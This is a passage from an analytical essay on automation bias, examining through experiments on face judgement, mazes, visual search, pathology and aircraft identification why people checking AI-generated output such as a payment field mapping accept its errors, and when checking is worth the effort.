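So a label can make people defer even when they have the means of checking in front of them, though here it did so in only one direction. The effect is small compared with the 1.4 points by which teachers missed the fair mark when they thought a colleague had given the 5. It is also unclear from the experiment whether the teachers who deferred had read the list. The researchers attribute nearly three-quarters of the label's effect to how able teachers thought the algorithm was. That estimate is shaky because teachers rated its ability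 only after they had marked the exercise. According to the paper, they also rated algorithms below colleagues in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) found no effect of labelling guidance as AI or human. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance labelled as coming from either people or an AI, and the guidance was right exactly half of the time. On average, people followed 17.9 of the 40 wrong pieces of guidance when the label said AI and 16.7 when it said human, a difference that was not significant. Accuracy was 66% and 67% respectively, about the same as in an earlier study in which people had no guidance.

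*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment closer to office work, in which 977 students, graduates and professionals screened abstracts to decide which papers to include in a literature review. Some saw an AI's recommendation in favour of a paper, some saw its disapproval and some saw no AI verdict. The verdicts consistently shifted people's decisions. The name of a prestigious journal had much less influence, mainly leading people to include irrelevant papers. But the experiment compared an AI's verdict with no verdict, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the AI's authority. People might have followed a colleague's verdict just as readily. The comparison with journal names doesn't settle this, because a journal's name carries less information about a paper's relevance than a direct recommendation does.

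A label can also make people think better of the same advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated diagnostic advice as better when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than from a human radiologist. All of the advice was correct, so the study can't show whether the label would have made them accept more errors. The machine label doesn't always carry more weight, however. In the eye-tracking data from *Label Effects* (2026), people relied heavily on source labels when judging how far to trust something, and they paid more attention to labels naming a human.

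Neat formatting may make checkers trust a table more without making it more accurate. Pearson and colleagues note that people usually judge how sure a speaker is from pauses, stumbles and rephrasing. AI output has none of these, so readers may take it to be confident. The mapping doesn't show whether the tool chose `net_amt` over `charge_amt` by a wide or narrow margin, whereas a human colleague might have written "I think" beside it. This explanation is plausible, but Pearson and colleagues offer it as background and did not test it.

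### People who distrust the tool

People can also give a tool too little weight. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion*, in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them according to the accuracy of their choice. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. Romeo and Conti also note that the first failure of a reliable system can be especially damaging to trust.

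An analyst who finds a bad row near the top of a mapping might therefore become suspicious of the other 199, but it is less certain that this happens in practice. In the emissions study, people whose first three values were wrong treated later ones much like everyone else did, and a checker who overlooks an error has no reason to lose trust in the tool. The forecasting experiments also differ from this task, because people chose whether to use a model at all and could not look up the right answer first, as an analyst with the documentation can.

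Experts sometimes discount an AI before it has made any mistake. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish family doctors to estimate the chance that a patient had a urinary tract infection, before and after a test result. Some doctors believed the result came from an AI tool, and others believed it came from a dipstick, a common urine test. Both tests supposedly detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of uninfected patients. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third practically ignored it.

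By Bayes' rule, a positive result with these figures doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third. A doctor who starts at 50% should therefore move to 67% after a positive result and to 25% after a negative one. The doctors allowed for this difference with the dipstick, but they gave too little weight to a negative result from the AI and were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after it. They had used dipsticks for years and had never used the AI tool, so unfamiliarity may explain the gap better than distrust of AI as such, and a new mapping tool would also be unfamiliar.

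Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who checked facts online gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated the accuracy of their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. It seems people can underrate a tool and still check its output less carefully.

### Does distrust make a better checker?

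Several studies find that people who like AI miss more of its errors. Beck and colleagues found this, but they surveyed people's attitudes rather than assigning them. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people who accepted more biased advice from an AI were also more willing to trust AI in health care (a correlation of 0.35). Neither result shows that reducing someone's trust would make them a better checker, since people who distrust AI may reject more of its output whether or not it is correct.

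Pearson and colleagues' data bear on that possibility, because they calculated d′ and c. As they define the counts, a hit is a correct judgement after correct guidance and a false alarm is an incorrect judgement after wrong guidance. With these definitions, d′ measures how well people told good guidance from bad, and c measures how readily they followed it. (The paper describes c as a leaning towards calling faces real, but the averages fit the other reading. People followed 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.87 and a c of −0.26, close to the reported 0.90 and −0.28.)

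Among people who saw the AI label, those with fewer negative feelings about AI had a lower d′, but attitudes to AI had no significant relation to c. Among people who saw the human label, attitudes to AI had no such relation to d′. So when guidance was labelled as AI, the people who were warier of AI were better at telling good guidance from bad, and were not merely more likely to reject it. This is evidence for the trust explanation, but it comes from one study that did not assign people's attitudes and used guidance no more accurate than chance.

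Trust might lower d′ by making people read less. The checker in the earlier example accepts 90% of right rows and 30% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.80. If this person comes to trust the tool and accepts one row in three without reading it, they accept 93% of right rows and 53% of wrong ones overall. Their d′ falls to about 1.42, although they understand the documentation as well as before.

The effect of distrust therefore depends on how the checker responds. If distrust sends them back to the documentation for the rows they had been skipping, d′ recovers and they catch more errors with little downside. If they only become quicker to reject, the table may get worse, as it did with the suspicious checker described earlier. It is risky for a manager to tell staff to be suspicious of the tool unless this also gets them to open the documentation.

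### An experiment that could isolate trust

To separate trust from the other explanations, researchers would have to randomly vary how much people trusted the tool and know whether they had read the evidence. They could give analysts the same mapping, with known errors, and tell half of them that the tool had got 95% of rows right on an earlier project and the other half that it had got 70% right on a different one. Both statements could be true. Some analysts in each half would see the relevant sentence of the documentation next to each row, and the others would have to look it up. Another group would make the mapping without seeing the tool's output. At the end, the researchers would ask everyone what the documentation said about a few of the fields.

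The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of accepted errors | When the sentence is next to the row | When people hear that the tool is better | When people work without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool | People pass wrong rows although they can say what the sentence means | They pass more wrong rows, even those they have read about | They make fewer of the tool's errors |
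| Saving effort | They pass far fewer wrong rows | They look things up less, but pass no more errors if the sentence is next to the row | They make fewer of the tool's errors |
| Unfamiliar material | They pass about as many wrong rows | It makes little difference | They make many of the same errors |

The mapping should contain only a few wrong rows, as a real one would, and the researchers should report d′ and c as well as the number of errors caught.

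## The view that accepting the output saves effort

Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had probably acted before reading the gauges. A second explanation of automation bias is that people skip checks like this when they expect to gain too little for the time and attention they take. On this view, the checker who passes the `net_amt` row never reads the words "after fees", because looking up a row that is probably right seems like a waste of two minutes.

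### When checking a row pays

The trade-off depends on four quantities. Let p be the checker's estimate of the chance that a row is wrong, and d the chance that the checker will spot the error if they look. Let L be the minutes of work an error causes if it gets through, and c the minutes it takes to check the row.

A checker who accepts the row unread expects to lose pL. A checker who looks always pays c, and still loses L if the row is wrong and they miss the error, which happens with probability p(1 − d). Checking therefore pays when

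c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

Suppose an error that reaches the ledger takes 60 minutes to trace and put right, and looking up a row takes 2 minutes. The left-hand side is then the time that checking one row can expect to save:

| Believed chance that the row is wrong (p) | Chance of spotting the error (d) | Expected saving | Worth 2 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.4 minutes | Yes |
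| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.96 minutes | No |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.93 minutes | No |

The 0.31 comes from the emissions study, where 31% of people caught the value that broke the definition rules. Checking breaks even when the checker thinks one row in 24 is wrong if d is 0.8, or about one row in nine if d is 0.31.

Even when checking saves time, the gain can be small. Checking all 200 rows of a mapping with 10 errors takes 400 minutes and saves 480, a net gain of 80 minutes, or 0.4 minutes per row. The rule also ignores correct rows that a checker wrongly changes. If each of those mistakes also wastes an hour, a checker who makes them in 1% of the correct rows loses 0.57 minutes per row, which is more than the gain from checking.

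Trust affects a checker's estimate of p. A checker who hears that the tool is excellent may lower that estimate from 0.05 to 0.02 and stop looking, although the tool is no better than before. Unfamiliarity affects d and c. Someone who doesn't know what "net" means in the payment service's documentation takes longer to find the relevant sentence and is less likely to see the problem once they have found it. Two analysts could therefore accept the same row without checking it for different reasons, one because they overrate the tool and the other because they have realised that looking wouldn't help. Warning the second analyst about the tool would achieve little, because even if it doubled their estimate of p to 0.10, the expected saving would be only 1.86 minutes.

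The rule undervalues learning when it is applied row by row. No single row could save enough time to make up for an hour spent studying the payment service's terms. But if that hour raised d from 0.31 to 0.8, checking all 200 rows would go from not being worthwhile to saving 80 minutes, which is more than the hour spent studying.

Under the rule, the checker also has no reason to look for E126, the code missing from the error catalogue, since there is no row to check. If reading every code in the documentation takes 30 minutes, and d and L are 0.8 and 60 as before, the search is worthwhile only if the checker thinks the chance of a missing code is above 62.5%. A gap that leads a shop to record money it hasn't received may do far more harm than an hour's lost work, but a checker who has never seen the gap has little reason to expect that much harm.

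### Experiments that varied the cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this view with mazes. Participants had to find the true exit of each maze from four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). Across five studies with 731 people, the researchers varied how hard the suggestion was to check and how much a right answer was worth. In four of the studies, they measured how many of the AI's wrong suggestions people accepted.

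The researchers tried to keep trust constant. They gave the AI no name, called its answers suggestions, and told participants nothing about its accuracy. Participants saw it make mistakes during practice but got no feedback in the main task. In the rule's terms, the researchers wanted to change d, L and c without changing p.

People who saw only the suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The researchers also showed some participants the AI's proposed path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In the largest mazes, people who could see the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In the smaller ones it made no detectable difference, presumably because people could solve those without much help.

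Some people received the path as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path drawn, and about as many as people who saw no path. In a small exploratory study, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

The researchers also varied the bonus for each correct answer. In the largest mazes, 114 people could earn $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the experiment and $0.50 in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. In the last study, 76 people chose between a fixed payment for solving a maze with only the suggested exit and a smaller payment for solving it with the path as well. They gave up more money for the path when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn path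 than for written directions.

The bonus result is the best evidence that people weigh effort against reward, because the same people did the same kind of maze and only the reward for a right answer changed. The maze-size result is more ambiguous. A large maze takes longer to check, but it is also easier to get lost in, so some people who accepted a wrong exit may have tried to check it and failed.

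In the emissions study, by contrast, a bonus had no meaningful effect. This is consistent with the rule if participants did not know which figures were valid, because a larger L does little for someone whose d is low. The emissions bonus also went only to the most accurate tenth of participants, whereas the maze bonus rewarded every correct answer. The emissions study also found that people who had to type in corrections accepted more errors, which fits the rule more directly.

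The maze results may not carry over fully to office work. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, and people are less likely to enjoy checking a 200-row mapping. A wrong path through a maze also visibly hits a wall, but nothing in the `net_amt` row shows that it is wrong.

### Attention that goes to other tasks

People also accept output without reading it because they are busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central role in both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. The students in Skitka's simulator were in this position, and so is an analyst who checks a mapping while answering support requests.

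The cost rule can account for this if c includes the value of whatever the checker would otherwise be doing. If spending two minutes on a row delays urgent work worth three minutes, c is three minutes, and a saving of 2.4 minutes no longer justifies the check.

Other findings in the review are harder to interpret. Complacency and automation bias both appeared in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. This is consistent with the effort view, because telling people to be careful doesn't make checking quicker or the consequences of errors worse for them. But it is equally consistent with people's attention drifting without any decision to stop checking. A manager can influence a deliberate choice by changing the effort checking takes or the consequences of errors, whereas people whose attention lapses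 may sincerely believe that they have checked.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that overloaded users sometimes defer to the AI and sometimes stop using it, and that researchers don't know why. It also reports that studies of similar systems have produced conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias.

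### Why people miss rare errors

As tools improve, errors become rarer, and research on visual search suggests that people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

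Other researchers have found the same effect with driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it also appears in trained radiologists and airport security officers. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches and found that people are especially prone to miss extremely rare items.

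Explanations differ in how much choice they attribute to the searcher. When targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, takes this to mean that they demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner. Someone following the cost rule would do much the same, since a lower p makes a long search less worthwhile. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people mentally disengage from the task more often, which is harder to describe as a strategy. The Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over the effect and can't overcome it just by telling themselves that the search matters. However, *Graded prioritisation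 of targets in search* finds that rewards reduce the effect, so people seem to have some control over it.

Some of these misses are simply hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer:

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
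|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had evidently noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Their responses took less than three seconds on average. A checker who spends a minute or two on each row and can go back is less likely to make that kind of mistake. The tendency to stop searching early or lose concentration is therefore the part of the effect most likely to carry over to tables.

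In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to find a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI, whose accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%, drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. Even a poor AI could help when it was right, but people were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate. Participants also found it much harder to spot a T that the AI had missed than a box around the wrong shape. In the same way, a missing E126 is harder for a checker to notice than a wrong `net_amt` row.

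A better tool can still leave fewer errors in the finished table, even if its checkers become less alert. Suppose a checker spots 90% of errors when a fifth of the rows are wrong, 80% when one in 20 is, and 70% when one in 100 is. With L still at 60 minutes and a table of 200 rows:

| Share of rows wrong | Share of errors spotted | Expected saving from checking a row | Errors left if every row is checked | Errors left if no row is checked |
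|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 10.8 minutes | 4 | 40 |
| 5% | 80% | 2.4 minutes | 2 | 10 |
| 1% | 70% | 0.42 minutes | 0.6 | 2 |

The best tool with no checking leaves fewer errors than the worst tool with full checking. But the saving per row falls so far that a checker who follows the rule will stop checking. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot than assumed in these figures. If a better tool stops misspelling codes but still confuses net with gross, d would fall towards the 31% found in the emissions study.

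### The case for accepting

Accepting a tool's output is reasonable when p is low enough, and for some field mappings it now seems to be very low. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 correctly matched all 67 fields across nine datasets on video games, companies and music. So did the data engineers, who were graduate students on a data integration course. Two of the datasets had column names like "Attribute_1", so the model had to infer each column's meaning from its values. For instance, it distinguished a company's assets from its revenue by the size of the numbers. A program that compared column names had an average F1 of 0.32 on the same data.

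The matching cost six cents in total. The researchers also had the model set up the rest of the work of combining the datasets, and its results were broadly comparable to the students'. The model's setup took about two hours of unattended computing for each subject, whereas the students needed at least 19 hours of work. Someone checking the model's 67 matches at two minutes each would have spent over two hours and found no errors.

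Tools have also improved at a related task, judging whether two records describe the same entity. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), language models released in early 2023 had F1 scores of 92–94%, while those released in late 2025 scored 98–99%. The rule-based system already in use for the job scored 91%.

Checking can also take more time than the tool saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that where an AI is much more accurate than people, removing people from the process would give the best results.

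This is a strong case, but it depends on knowing that p is low for the mapping in question, and a perfect score on 67 fields doesn't quite establish that. A tool that got 4.4% of fields wrong, slightly above the 4.2% at which checking becomes worthwhile in the example, would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting 67 in a row right. The 67 fields were also relatively easy. They came from small, flat tables in which each field had at most one counterpart, and the datasets were public, so the model may have been trained on them. The researchers say that performance on private or specialised data is still an open question.

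Error rates are much higher on harder material. *ConStruM* (2026) tests a method that uses the context of fields to match them. The method mapped two sets of health-record tables to a common medical data model, and was right for 61.9% of 155 fields in one set and 68.4% of 38 decisions in the other. With 38% of rows wrong, checking a row saves about 18 minutes for a checker who spots 80% of errors, and about 7 minutes even for one who spots 31%. In *SINT-Flow* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to design a combined schema as well as match columns to it, and its F1 score for the matching was 84%.

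These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and measures differ, and newer models may do better on all of them. Still, the range is wide enough that a tool's general reputation is a poor guide to p. An analyst should estimate p from how the tool has done on similar material. The payment mapping depends on how private documentation defines a word, so the perfect score on public datasets is weak evidence that the tool will get it right.

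### When others bear the cost of errors

A checker who always accepts the output adds nothing, even where accepting it is right. The table is the same after the check as before it, and the organisation has paid for the checker's time. If nobody can check well enough to make it worthwhile, dropping the check openly would be better than keeping it in name only.

A check in name only can also do harm, because other people rely on it. Suppose the ledger team would look up the rows themselves if they thought 5% were wrong, since each lookup would save them 2.4 minutes on average. If they believe an analyst has already caught 80% of the errors, they will expect only 1% of rows to be wrong and a lookup to save only 0.48 minutes, so they skip it. If the analyst didn't read anything either, 5% of the rows are still wrong and nobody has checked them.

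The rule also gives different results depending on whose time it counts. The analyst spends all of c, but much of L usually falls on other people, such as the accountant who has to work out why the ledger doesn't balance. In the example where checking takes 2 minutes and saves 2.4, checking is worthwhile for the analyst only if they bear at least 83% of the loss.

The gap widens as errors become more serious. If an error costs the firm 600 minutes, checking a row saves the firm 24 minutes on average. But an analyst who bears a twentieth of the loss saves only 1.2 minutes of their own time, and so still has no reason to spend two minutes checking. Skipping the check can therefore be reasonable for the analyst but bad for the firm, or for people outside it, such as the sub-postmasters who faced prosecution when the British Post Office's accounting system went wrong.

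Managers can make this worse by rewarding speed. American Banker reports that Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety. Automation bias was the most common answer, at 34%, followed by misaligned incentives, at 27%. On the effort view, these are much the same problem. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, said that people with an incentive to speed through a process will probably defer to the AI.

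Who bears the loss from an error also matters when interpreting laboratory evidence. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people judged whether faces matched, and their performance dropped steeply when the AI's advice was wrong. The researchers note that participants faced no adverse consequences for wrong decisions, so they may have had little reason to examine the advice closely. Experiments like this may overstate how often analysts accept errors they will have to answer for, and may better predict the behaviour of analysts who never hear about a mapping again after signing it off.

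## The view that checkers cannot spot errors in unfamiliar material

A checker may read the documentation carefully and still pass a wrong row because they don't know enough to see the mistake. Someone who has never dealt with card fees, for example, may read the definitions of `net_amt` and `gross_amount` as two descriptions of "the payment". This person has not deferred to the tool over their own reading, or skipped the reading to save time.

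The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from automated systems: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Neither reason quite fits someone who reads "after its fee" but does not recognise it as a sign of an error. In the cost rule, this person's chance of spotting the error (d) stays low however long they look.

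### Copying errors and rule errors

Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for why checkers overlook copying errors and missing rows. A checker can find a misspelt code, or the missing E126, by comparing the codes in the table with those in the documentation, and a short program could do the same.

This view explains the `net_amt` row much better, because the documentation gives the definitions but assumes that the reader understands why the difference between them matters. Similarly, in the emissions study, far fewer people caught a number that broke the definition rules than a misspelt or invented one.

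Experts also miss errors that take judgement to see. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 1.8 for the checker in the earlier example. The experts caught more of the larger errors, from 29% of ratings that were two points off to 41% at three points and 55% at four. Rating a lesson leaves more room for disagreement than checking a mapping, so some of the misses may reflect differences of opinion.

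### Marketers checking data analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people who knew the business subject but not the technical methods. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a degree, used marketing data at least monthly and had never worked in programming or data science. Each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical television company. A language model had written and run the code for the analyses, but participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results, which the researchers had edited to make sure it matched the code.

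The researchers took several steps to prevent blind trust and careless reading. Every task included a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base payment.

Participants still missed many serious flaws. They did not consistently catch any of them, only one person noticed many of them, and nobody noticed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Three examples show that specialist knowledge was not always the obstacle:

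| What the AI did | What a checker needed to notice it | How many noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Tested a single price, $1,000, when the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | General reasoning | 5 of 10 |
| Explained sudden sales peaks without considering holidays | Basic marketing knowledge | A minority |
| Looked for the best sales plan only within past levels of spending and other factors | General reasoning | None |

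People were more likely to notice an explicit mistake than something the AI had left out. For example, nobody listed the extra variables the AI should have created to predict sales. Some criticisms were also wrong. One manager said the AI should have used more data for testing its model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

Participants did find technical flaws, however. Of the flaws they identified, 72% involved data science, 33% involved marketing and 41% needed neither kind of knowledge (a flaw could belong to more than one group). These percentages cover only the flaws people found, so they do not show what share of the technical flaws people missed.

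### What the reformatted answers changed

Virk and Liu suspected that participants had overlooked the AI's decisions because the decisions were hard to spot in paragraphs, or because participants could not think of alternatives. They recruited 18 more professionals and had the AI produce new answers to the same tasks. Each person saw four answers set out as separate steps and four that also listed two alternatives for every step. Nine people saw each version of each task.

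The single tested price was the only flaw that people noticed clearly more often in the step-by-step layout. Eight of nine people noticed it in that layout, compared with five of ten in the first survey. After the alternatives were added, four of nine noticed it. These groups are very small, and if the layout had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between five of ten and eight of nine would arise by chance about one time in seven. The AI's answers were also new, so the flaw may have been easier to see for reasons unrelated to the layout.

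The alternatives had mixed effects. On three tasks where the alternatives were technical and the real flaws were simple, people found more flaws without seeing the alternatives. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, although these had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have prompted people to think more deeply in general, but they call this early evidence.

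They conclude that people struggled to apply their marketing knowledge or critical thinking in an unfamiliar technical setting. A marketing professional surely knows that holidays affect sales, but may not think of it while reading about statistical methods. Similarly, an accountant who understands gross and net might miss the `net_amt` error in a long table of field names and conversions, because nothing in the table prompts them to think about accounting.

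Given the warnings, trust is unlikely to explain most of the misses, but lack of effort might. Only three people could win the bonus, and Virk and Liu report that some participants seemed uninterested in the details. However, whether people recognised that an alternative was better than the AI's choice was unrelated to their professional experience or the time they spent on each task.

### Knowing the task and knowing about AI

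If people accept errors because they lack knowledge, more experienced people should accept fewer, but studies of experience measure different things. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI, and ask researchers to report all three. In the payment mapping, knowledge of the subject means understanding payments and ledgers. Knowledge of AI might include knowing that language models sometimes match fields because their names are similar. A checker who knew this could work out which rows to suspect, but not what the payment service means by "net".

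#### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) focused on knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictures of aircraft showed friendly or enemy planes. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. Part of the aircraft was hard or impossible to see in these rounds. In most of them, people gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

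Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz results, familiarity with AI, use of AI applications and programming experience into an index of AI background. In their statistical model, 20% of people with the lowest score changed their answer after the AI's advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate score and fell to 16% for people with the highest score. They compare this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They suggest that people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with some background trust it too much, and people with a lot judge it more realistically.

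The curve shows how often people changed their answer. Switching from a wrong answer to right advice counted the same as the opposite, so the curve measures reliance, not automation bias. The fall at the top is also less certain than it looks. The paper's coefficients give 16% at a score of 1, but its summary statistics show no score above 0.86, where the same formula gives about 19%. Three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31, and the modelled curve was still rising at that point. The simple averages also rose and then fell, with an earlier peak, but relatively few people scored high enough to show what happens to experts.

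The experiment also measured skill at the task itself, though not very well. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5. Those who got none right changed more than 25% of their later answers after AI advice, while those who got all five right changed 18%. But the practice scores varied little more than they would have if everyone had guessed (a standard deviation of 1.21 against 1.12), so much of the difference between a low and a high score was luck. Horowitz and Kahn treat the score as a measure of self-confidence, which makes sense because participants knew how well they had done.

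#### West Point cadets and the public

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI, with an average background score of 0.41 against 0.25. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52%.

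The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones where the advice was right, so the percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people. Using a model, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of the rounds where it was wrong, and the public in 18.2%.

The cadets had more of both kinds of knowledge, so this result could support either as a protection. When the researchers accounted for AI background, practice accuracy, trust in AI, age and sex together, only membership of the West Point group had a significant effect. The cadets may have had better training or taken the task more seriously, or the five practice rounds may have been too few to measure skill properly. The researchers also surveyed the cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022, and they say they cannot prove that military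 training made the difference.

The researchers found that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who therefore had no reason to change it. The advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so otherwise 45% would mean that almost everyone who received correct advice ignored it.

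#### Years of practice in pathology

The clearest evidence about knowledge of the task comes from the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images without help. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's predictions. "Experience" here means years of work in the field. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI:

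reliance = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

where I is the person's first estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. Someone who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. The average was 0.51.

The researchers grouped people into those with under 5, 5 to 10, 10 to 15 and over 15 years of experience. Each step up in experience lowered reliance by 0.06, so the most experienced group relied on the AI about 0.18 less than the least experienced, other things being equal. People who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. But only two participants had under five years, and 15 had more than 15, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

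Relying less on the AI does not necessarily mean accepting fewer of its errors. The AI improved the experts' estimates on average, and *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that experienced people may also make too little use of good advice. Experience did not fully protect people either, since this mostly senior group accounted for all 38 cases in which someone abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one.

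### The theory of technology dominance

Accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed a theory in 1998 to explain why professional firms had largely given up on expert systems, which were programs that stored specialists' knowledge for others to use. The user's own knowledge is central to the theory. The original version had eight propositions in three groups, according to Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*.

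Four propositions describe when people rely on a system. Among people with little or moderate experience of a task, those with less experience rely on the system more. People also rely on it more when the task is complex. When experienced people face a complex task, they rely on the system more if they are familiar with it, and more if it works through the problem as they would.

Under the theory, relying on a system improves decisions when the user's expertise is well matched to the system's, but when the system has far more expertise, the risk of a poor decision rises as the user's expertise falls. In this account, novices may give the system the wrong information, because gathering and interpreting it takes expertise, and they can't judge whether the answer is reasonable. For example, an analyst new to both of the systems being mapped might give a mapping tool an outdated version of the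 documentation and then be unable to notice that the output looks odd.

The last two propositions are that people lose skills when they keep using a system that does the work for them, and that a profession that depends on such systems stops developing its knowledge. Sutton and colleagues describe a company that introduced software for corporate tax planning and discontinued it a few years later. By then, the employees who had once done the work could no longer do it. Analysts who only check mappings and never make them may likewise remain unfamiliar with the material.

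Much of the evidence that Sutton and colleagues review fits the theory. An insolvency system made novices' judgements more biased, while experts used its advice to reduce their biases. Some doctors using a diagnostic system gave up their own diagnosis when the system did not suggest it, and in 5.2% of all cases the diagnosis they gave up was correct. Doctors with more experience, which here again means knowledge of the task, did this less often.

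In another experiment in the review, novices assessed a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud. Those whose software led them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses that were not on the list than those whose software let them record their findings freely. Both groups were novices, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. The fixed list seems to have narrowed their search, and a finished error catalogue could similarly keep a checker from looking for E126.

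Support for the theory is also uneven. Sutton and colleagues, two of whom created it, found only one experiment that tested all four reliance propositions together. All its participants rated their familiarity with the system as high, so the experiment could not show whether familiarity mattered. *Lessons From The Literature On The Theory Of Technology Dominance*, a review of studies of the theory, adds factors such as trust, confidence and explanations to the model. Researchers cannot easily assign expertise at random, so experts and novices may differ in other ways, such as how much responsibility they bear for mistakes.

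### Ignorance or automation bias?

By the test set out earlier, an error that people would have made without the tool is due to ignorance, not automation bias. Suppose 60 of 100 analysts match `gross_amount` wrongly using only the documentation, and 75 of another 100 similar analysts pass the tool's wrong row. Ignorance can account for 60 of the 75 errors, and the tool for the other 15. If only 10 analysts had made a mistake without the tool, the tool would account for 65.

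The studies differ a great deal in whether they allow this comparison:

| Study | What people did without the tool's answer | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
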